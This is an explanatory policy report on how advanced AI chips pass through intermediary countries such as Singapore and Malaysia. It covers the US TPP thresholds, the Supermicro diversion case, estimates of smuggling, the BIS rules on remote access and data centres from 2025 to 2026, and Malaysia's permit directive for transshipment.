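# AI chip controls in intermediary countries: national checks, gaps between them and the case for common standards

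## How AI chips travel through intermediary countries

Companies and governments use advanced AI chips to train and run large AI models. American firms design most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful ones to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces that rule.

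Many AI chips reach their users through an intermediary country, or hub, where firms sell the chips, ship them, assemble them into servers or host them. A chip whose paperwork lists a hub as its destination can end up in China, and BIS has few officers of its own in the ports and warehouses where they could detect this. Since 2025, several hubs have begun doing their own checks, largely under American pressure. Some require export permits, some prosecute false statements about the buyer, and some look into who uses the data centres in their territory.

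### Which chips the controls cover

A customs officer who is to stop an advanced AI chip needs a test for one. The usual reference is the American measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Manufacturers already count them separately in their data sheets, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

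NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations, and the answer hardly changes: 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. (NVIDIA also advertises rates twice as high for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros. The US formula ignores those.)

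BIS set its thresholds in October 2023. The strictest control applies to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. It also applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. The density test is meant to prevent designers from avoiding the control by selling the same computing power in smaller pieces. Less strict controls apply to chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. A server that contains a controlled chip is also controlled.

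These thresholds have changed and will probably change again. The 2022 rule covered only chips that also had very fast links to other chips, so NVIDIA slowed the links and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen said in testimony to the US House science committee that BIS took twelve months to close that gap, and that NVIDIA's disclosed sales to China during that time exceeded $9 billion. NVIDIA then designed the H20, whose TPP of roughly 2,400 was just below the new thresholds, and in April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it too. An officer in a hub who uses last year's list of model names may therefore be looking for the wrong goods.

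### One order, from design to data centre

Suppose a cloud company registered in Singapore orders 100 servers, each with eight H100-class chips, for a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. This is an ordinary route for such chips.

The chip begins as a design in California. Customs officers have no physical product to inspect yet, but the United States claims authority over the finished chip wherever it goes because the design and the tools behind it are American. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, then makes the processor, mostly in Taiwan. Memory comes largely from South Korea, and a packaging plant joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks advanced logic, memory and packaging as the inputs under strain from demand. So few plants can do this work that Taiwan and South Korea could in principle account for nearly every chip. At this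 stage, though, they usually cannot know who will use a given chip, because often nobody has decided.

Next, a server maker mounts the chips on boards and the boards in cabinets. Much of this happens in Taiwan, and some in the United States, Mexico and Malaysia. Each country can compare the chips that come in with the servers that go out, and can ask for serial numbers. It also has to track goods that its customs records list as components when they arrive and as computers when they leave.

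The sale follows a different route from the goods. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, distinguishes direct customers, such as distributors and server makers, from indirect customers who buy through them. Two direct customers accounted for 36% of that year's revenue. The Singapore company in the example would probably be an indirect customer, because NVIDIA bills the server maker, which then bills the Singapore company. The Singaporean authorities could check the company's registration, invoices and bank payments, and whether it told the seller the truth about the final user, but they might never have physical access to the servers.

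During shipping, Taiwan can hold the crates at departure, any country where they change planes or ships can hold them there, and Malaysia can hold them on arrival. Officials can see much less of what happens to the crates after they clear customs. An opinion piece from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), a graduate school in Singapore, argued that hubs regulate entry and exit fairly well but know little about what happens inside warehouses, where someone can relabel or reroute goods. In the last stage, technicians install the servers in Johor. Only Malaysia can send someone to check whether all 100 are there, and whether they are still there a year later.

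Trade law has its own words for these movements, and a single shipment can carry different names in different countries' laws.

| Term | Meaning | In the Johor order |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending goods out of a country; in US law, out of the United States | The server maker ships from Taiwan to Malaysia, which is an export in Taiwanese law |
| Re-export | Sending an item on from one foreign country to another | The same shipment, in US law |
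| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use inside one foreign country | The Johor company sells 20 of the servers to a firm in Kuala Lumpur |
| Transit | Passage through a country without entering its market | The aircraft refuels in Manila with the servers aboard |
| Transshipment | Transit in which the goods change vessel or vehicle | Handlers in Singapore move the crates from an aircraft to a lorry bound for Johor |
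| End user | The person or company that finally uses the chip | The cloud company, as distinct from its freight forwarder or its landlord |
| Diversion | Delivery of a controlled item to a user or destination other than the one declared or permitted | The crates go to Shenzhen |

In-country transfer is easy to overlook. No border is involved, so a state that checks chips only at its ports will not see one.

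### Four roles for a hub

An intermediary country can handle billing, transit or assembly, or host the data centre, and many hubs do several of these. The role determines which laws are useful. A country that handles billing has contracts and payments to examine, so its natural tools are company law and fraud law. A transit country has sealed crates and a cargo manifest for a few hours, so it needs customs powers that cover goods that never formally enter the country. A country that handles assembly has factories with inventories and can license what leaves them. A host country has the machines themselves, running for years.

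NVIDIA's revenue figures for Singapore show why the place where chips are billed should not be confused with the place where they are shipped. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, NVIDIA attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, 18% of its total and ten times the figure of two years earlier. The table sorted revenue by the address on the invoice. In a footnote, NVIDIA added that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, or less than about $2.6 billion. At least about 89% of the amount billed there was therefore for goods shipped elsewhere. Reading the full $23.7 billion as chips delivered to Singapore would make a city-state of six million people one of the world's largest users of AI hardware, and would invite the suspicion that most of the chips were being sent on to places they should not go.

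On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in August 2025, finance chief Colette Kress said that Singapore accounted for 22% of the quarter's billed revenue, and that over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States. This is the company's own account, and where a customer is based does not establish where the machines are. Still, it fits the customs evidence. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages estimated from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Smuggled chips tend to appear in such records under the wrong country, so the records are better evidence about the bulk of the trade than about smuggling. Even a small smuggled share could matter, since 1% of that quarter's Singapore billings is about $100 million, enough for some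 4,000 chips at $25,000 each.

NVIDIA changed the table in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year. It now sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and no longer lists Singapore separately. Under the old method, NVIDIA billed $17.1 billion to addresses in China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2025. The new method shows that customers with headquarters there bought $25.0 billion in the same year, so roughly $8 billion of their purchases were billed to addresses elsewhere. Much of that could be lawful, since NVIDIA also sells gaming cards and chips below the thresholds. Neither table shows where the chips are, and NVIDIA warns in both that the end customer and the shipping destination may differ from the place listed. For example, NVIDIA estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue listed under Taiwan by the new method in the latest year was for end customers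 in the United States and Europe.

A large billing figure is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, but it does give a hub's government reason to examine the paperwork. Singapore's own prosecutions start from the paperwork, since they concern alleged false statements to sellers.

### The indictment of March 2026

The largest criminal case so far over diversion through a hub became public on 19 March 2026, when the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York published *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the company.

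Prosecutors say that the servers were often assembled in the United States, and that the manufacturer shipped them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", which sent them on to China. This is an export followed by two re-exports. Each of the first two legs, taken alone, would have looked like normal trade to the country handling it, and only someone who knew about the third could tell that the declared end user was false. Prosecutors say the defendants supplied false documents about that end user, disguised the shipments, and showed inspectors non-working replicas after the real servers had gone. They say the defendants used the replicas in an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer and in preparing for an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

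The $2.5 billion figure in headlines about the case is the approximate value of everything Company-1 bought from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantify the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. For the rest of the period, they allege "massive quantities" without giving a total.

Sun has since pleaded guilty in Manhattan, on 8 October, according to the court docket (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The plea covered four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). It does not convict anyone else or establish the $2.5 billion figure. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’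 pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Liaw's trial has been moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when the case opened. Super Micro said that neither it nor its chief executive was a defendant (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

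It is also not publicly known which hub the servers passed through after Taiwan. Prosecutors said only that Company-1 was in "Southeast Asia". The Lee Kuan Yew School piece listed Singapore among the hubs that had come up in the wider investigation. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told parliament on 8 April that the United States had not approached the government with information about any Singaporean person or company in the case (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). The servers may not have passed through Singapore at all. In a separate American case, prosecutors allege that three people tried to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through Thailand (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

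### How much diversion there is

Nobody has counted the chips that reach China unlawfully, so the public figures are estimates from models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips in 2023, or at most a few thousand. CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips would have provided about a tenth of China's capacity for training AI models.

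The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It compares its results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, using a common unit, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. The unit leaves out memory and software, which also affect how much a chip is worth to its owner.

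| Smuggled to China, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways and blended the results. First, it added up every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 that chips had left the lawful supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected cases, which produced a median of 530,000. Second, it followed CNAS in multiplying the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, using journalists'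 interviews with sellers. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and arrived at about 700,000.

The agreement between the two sides is reassuring, but less than it appears, because the inputs are uncertain. The upward adjustment depends on the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch AI used a middle value of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%, though a note to the same report gives the upper end as 60%. On the resale side, there could have been anywhere from 20 to 200 sellers in 2025, and one seller might move from a couple of hundred to 12,000 chips a year.

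Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list of allegations. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000, and press reports of chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for about 111,000. If the Megaspeed chips are found in a warehouse in Malaysia, the diversion estimate will be much weaker. Epoch AI allowed for that possibility by setting the low end of its Megaspeed range at zero. Sun's guilty plea, which came after the estimate, makes the Supermicro allegation somewhat more credible but doesn't establish how many chips were diverted.

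The three estimates in the table are also not independent. ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI used the CNAS approach for the resale part of its estimate. Their overlap is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were separate. The case evidence alone seems enough to support the claim that tens of thousands of chips got through, but it is still unclear whether the total is nearer 300,000 or 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

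All these figures count only chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025, so they exclude chips that Chinese customers use remotely in data centres abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate amounts to roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. A hub that inspects shipments at random will therefore open many legal shipments for each smuggled one, but the few smuggled shipments it misses may still add substantially to China's computing power.

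## The United States rules that intermediary countries respond to

When a server maker in Taiwan ships NVIDIA servers to Malaysia, American law covers the shipment even though the goods never enter the United States. BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the goods themselves, wherever they are, so a controlled chip stays under the EAR however many times it changes hands. Hub governments have had to design their own checks around these rules while the US government kept rewriting them.

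### How American law follows a chip abroad

A dealer in Singapore who sends an American-made chip on to Malaysia is re-exporting it and may need an American licence, even if neither the dealer nor the buyer is American. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%, known as the *de minimis* level.

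TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so BIS relies mainly on the broader foreign direct product rule (FDPR). A foreign-made product falls under the EAR if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or produced it in a plant where an essential machine is a product of such technology. The product need not contain any American parts. Leading chip plants all use American machines, so the FDPR covers practically every advanced AI chip, including those designed by non-American companies.

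BIS wrote a version of the FDPR for advanced computing chips in October 2022, and at first it covered only chips bound for China. BIS later added more destinations, and since January 2025 the rule has applied worldwide. The November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

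Whether a chip under the EAR needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most of the rule changes since 2023 concern the destination, the recipient and the use.

US jurisdiction also gives American officers no power inside a Malaysian warehouse, which they can inspect only with Malaysia's consent. The US government can prosecute people it manages to arrest, fine companies that do business in America, and cut off a foreign buyer's future supplies. These threats are serious for a large cloud company but much less serious for a shell company set up for a single shipment.

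### The parent-company test of 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contained the chip thresholds described above. It took effect on 17 November 2023 and required exporters to get a licence to send controlled chips to most countries on three American lists. Country Group D:1 covers countries of national-security concern, D:4 covers those of missile-technology concern, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were on none of the three.

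BIS also required exporters to get a licence for any customer outside the United States that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company had its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. Without this rule, a Chinese company could have registered a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur and bought chips there as a Malaysian customer.

The test did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Singaporean company with no Chinese owner could therefore buy thousands of chips for a data centre in Johor without a licence and rent them all to a company in Shenzhen, provided it knew of no military or weapons use.

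Some of these rentals are large. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, is reportedly renting 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia for about $7 billion over five years (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). Neither company has said which chips they are. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, described a smaller arrangement in Norway, where TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, gained access to B200s through Nscale, a British data-centre company. Nscale's formal customer was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, and Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for a US share offering.

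### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, required a licence for exports of advanced chips to every country, then relaxed that requirement by tier. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau still could not import them. Nearly all other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, each received a national allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

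Companies that met security conditions could apply to import chips outside these allowances. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, "universal" authorisations were for companies headquartered in favoured countries, and "national" ones were for companies headquartered elsewhere (but not in D:5 countries or Macau). There was also an exception for small orders, though a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice to BIS.

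None of these controls ever operated. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, promised to leave the rule unenforced and said that a new one would follow. The replacement took eighteen months. Until then, the rule stayed in the regulations, but the only part in force was a requirement that BIS had moved into it.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

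That requirement was the parent-company test. BIS first placed it in § 744.23 of the EAR, and the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to § 742.6, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. The worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce was also in § 742.6, so an exporter could read the promise as covering the parent-company test too, and sell to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence. A law-firm note on Mondaq describes industry-wide confusion and a risk of inadvertent violations.

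BIS rejected that reading in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, stating that the promise did not cover chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau (BIS, 2026). The licence requirement had applied to those companies all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) treats the guidance as ending the ambiguity. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors.

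BIS was more lenient about chips that had already arrived. Data centres that might have received them without a valid licence could keep using and servicing them "until further notice", even though, in BIS's view, some of these sales may have been unlawful for a year.

The United States has suspended a similar ownership test for other goods. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for some or all American goods, and its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones that rule until 10 January 2027. A hub that screens buyers against American lists has to treat the two tests separately, because the parent-company test for advanced chips applies now, whether or not the parent is on the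 Entity List.

### Licences for five more countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaces the AI Diffusion Rule and took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule is 132 pages long and that BIS used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and comment. BIS appears not to have amended the rule or issued further guidance by early December.

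Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and anyone transferring the chips within those countries needs one too. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States. The party that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report these transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the reporting interval as monthly.

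In the earlier example of 100 servers ordered for Johor, the supplier needed no American licence until 18 November if the Singaporean cloud company had no Chinese parent. The supplier needs one now, and if the company later sells 20 of the servers to a firm in Kuala Lumpur, that sale needs a licence as well. If an American cloud company had ordered the same servers for Johor, a report would have been enough. BIS presumably trusts American companies more because it can reach them more easily, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local and European competitors in all five countries.

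BIS says it chose the five countries because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence, and questions how much new licences can achieve that better enforcement of the old ones could not. The objection about evidence seems fair. The criminal cases and press reports described earlier lend some support to including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but none involves Brazil or Indonesia. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish. Without country-specific reasons, though, listed governments cannot tell what they would have to fix to get off the list, and unlisted neighbours such as the Philippines do not know what would get them added.

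BIS also restored the older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed several licence exceptions and a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), chip factories and packaging plants must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. A less noticed part of the November rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer, or its parent company, is in a country that faces a licence requirement. A chip designer in Singapore may therefore have more trouble getting a chip made in Taiwan than it had in October, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI.

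### The control on data centres

The other main part of the rule covers renting and applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese customers access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. "Chinese customers" here is shorthand for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any D:5 country or Macau. Indirect access counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the control by renting through a reseller. BIS will decide applications case by case.

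BIS still regulates the movement of the chip and did not declare that renting one is an export. As Wiley notes, it narrowed its 2009 position without entirely abandoning it. The licence requirement depends on the chip's intended use. If a data centre buys chips for a bank in Kuala Lumpur and finds a Chinese tenant two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator then needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Because the control applies only after an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad, it does not appear to reach a data centre in Virginia whose chips never left the United States.

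Whether a supplier breaks the rules depends on what it knows. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a supplier can't protect itself by never asking who the tenants are. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. In the Norwegian case, they would have had to trace Spring (SG) Pte Ltd to ByteDance.

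The data-centre control also has no *de minimis* allowance, so a foreign company that builds controlled American chips into its own servers cannot avoid the control by showing that the chips make up only a small part of the product.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. The Johor order of 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, would just exceed the threshold if Chinese customers rented all of it.

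It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. NVIDIA's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, again without the "sparse" rates, so its TPP is about 36,000 and about 333 chips, or 42 servers, reach the threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway come to roughly six times the threshold. Tencent's 100,000 chips would come to about 130 times the threshold if they were H100s. BIS set the threshold in TPP rather than in chips, so fewer chips will fit under it as chips get faster, unless BIS raises it.

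A Chinese company can still do useful work below the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 AI model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same job would have taken about five months on 757 of these chips. Leading developers now use far more computing power than that, so the limit probably keeps Chinese companies from training the largest models on chips at a single rented site.

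They could, however, rent at several sites. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings. But 700 H100s at each of three unconnected sites would seem to be allowed. Training one model across such sites is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model for customers is much easier to split up, and BIS says it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

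It also matters whether tenants' computing power is counted separately or together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one building, no single company is near the threshold, but together they are well above it. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and on how computing power is added up.

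The table applies the rule to some simple cases, assuming that the customers use the chips for general AI work.

| Chips and place | Buyer and user | American requirement since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 H100s, Malaysia | A Singaporean company, for itself | Licence, because of the destination |
| 800 H100s, Malaysia | An American company, for itself | No licence, but a monthly report |
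| 800 H100s, Malaysia | An American company, to rent to a Chinese one | Licence, because of the use |
| 2,000 B200s, Norway | A British company, to rent to a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary | Licence, because of the use |
| 500 H100s, Norway | A British company, to rent to a Chinese one | No licence, because the total is below the threshold |
| 500 H100s, Norway | A Chinese company's Norwegian subsidiary, for itself | Licence, because of the parent company |

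As the last two rows show, a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence to own even one controlled chip, but it can still rent several hundred without a licence.

### The exception for recommender systems

The data-centre control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a good deal to companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, which run large social media services.

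The exception is also hard to enforce. A chip can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and the change isn't visible from outside the building. To rely on the exception, an operator has to know both who its tenant is and what the tenant is running, but many cloud companies promise not to monitor what their customers run.

### Services that already exist

BIS gave data centres that were already above the threshold until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that the restrictions would affect an operator's future chip purchases more than its use of chips already running. A separate 30-day grace period covers some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect.

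Operators must obtain the licence by the deadline, not just apply for it. Comments close on 19 January, only four weeks earlier, so operators will probably have to apply under the present text, regardless of the comments they submit.

Past rentals are also in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators can point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, in which it said that access over a network was outside the EAR.

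### Why the government acted, and who wrote the rule

BIS calls the data-centre control "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy a chip without a licence could rent the same chip in Johor and train the same model on it, and BIS argues that such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

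The argument is sound within its limits, but the United States has loosened its own policy on direct sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export NVIDIA's H200, and comparable or weaker chips, to China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more memory. A hub government may reasonably wonder how hard it should work to stop a chip that BIS might itself approve for sale to China.

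In a press statement dated 15 November, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The officials who must now answer exporters' questions about linked data centres and recommender systems may not be the ones who wrote it.

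A week later, BIS put Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of one of the largest diversion allegations, on its Entity List. The listing added to the doubts about drafting. Chris McGuire, an export-control analyst, objected that BIS had not applied the FDPR to it, so it did not ban shipments to Megaspeed of NVIDIA chips made in Taiwan. Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) reports McGuire's two possible explanations, a drafting error or a deliberate weakening. His complaint concerns the listing, not the rule of 19 November. He favours country-wide licences over "whack-a-mole" listings of single companies, and noted that the new rule already requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia.

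### The warning to other governments

BIS must now review licence applications for five more countries, assess data centres anywhere in the world and read monthly reports. Bureaucracy Times questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce all this and how anyone will measure success. BIS has shifted much of the checking to companies, which must investigate their own customers. That should work for large cloud companies with legal departments, but a smuggler will supply a false customer.

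BIS is also putting pressure on governments. It says it will be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. It says these countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and a lower status in the American export control system. Foreign people and companies involved in the evasion could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans.

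Import restrictions are unusual among these measures because they would affect a country's sales to the United States, which for Malaysia or Thailand include far more than electronics. Even a government with little interest in AI chips would therefore have reason to pay attention. But the threat does not come with specific requirements, so a country could license chip exports, as Malaysia already does, prosecute false declarations or inspect its data centres, and still not know whether Washington would consider its efforts enough.

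## Malaysia's permit rule for exports, transshipment and transit

Malaysia had its own control on AI chips for sixteen months before BIS added it to the countries that need an American licence. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that anyone who sends high-performance American AI chips out of the country, or through it, needs a permit. Malaysia acted under pressure from the United States, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The legal text is narrower than the announcement, and the difference affects which exports to China are illegal in Malaysia.

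### Listed and unlisted goods

Malaysia's main export-control law is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which Parliament passed to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The minister can put goods on a Strategic Items List by publishing an order. Section 9 requires a permit to export, transship or bring in transit any listed item, even if its intended use is harmless.

Section 12 of the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) is a catch-all control, a rule that covers unlisted items when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. An exporter must give at least 30 days' notice if the authorities have informed the exporter that the item will or may serve a "restricted activity", or if the exporter otherwise knows or has reason to believe this. A restricted activity is anything that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with people who do such work.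 The authorities then decide whether the export can go ahead and whether it needs a permit.

AI chips were not on the list in July 2025, so MITI used section 12. The binding text is MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The Controller is the official who runs the permit system.

### What an exporter has to do

Suppose the Singaporean cloud company with 100 servers in Johor decides to move 20 of them to a data centre in Bangkok. It first checks its hardware against the directive's annex, whose chip thresholds exactly match the American ones of October 2023. An H100 is well above the main threshold and belongs in category 3U090, while a server containing H100s belongs in 4U090. The American equivalents are 3A090 and 4A090, so a company that has already classified its goods for BIS has little more to do. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt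 if their TPP is below 4,800, so NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, is not exempt.

MITI copied BIS's thresholds but not everything BIS has added since. The United States added a separate licence requirement for NVIDIA's H20, but the chip falls just outside every category in MITI's annex. Unless another entry on the Strategic Items List covers it, an H20 can leave Malaysia without notice to MITI.

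The company next fills in the form that comes with MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* and emails it to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. The form covers the chip's model, maker and country of origin, the number of units, the end user's name and address, the end use, the route and the final destination. The company must also state whether the end user is a military body and whether it is under any sanctions. It must attach the American re-export licence, "if applicable", and the chip's export classification and data sheets.

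The form has no field for the end user's parent company or for serial numbers. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Bangkok could truthfully enter Thailand as its country, even though American law treats it as Chinese because of its parent. If the 20 servers later turned up in Shenzhen, no one could use the form alone to match them to the shipment MITI had assessed.

The secretariat replies by email on whether the company needs a permit, but the guideline sets no deadline for the reply. MITI usually aims to process applications in five working days, according to its *Announcements* (2025). Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can ask for one permit covering several shipments, and the secretariat decides case by case.

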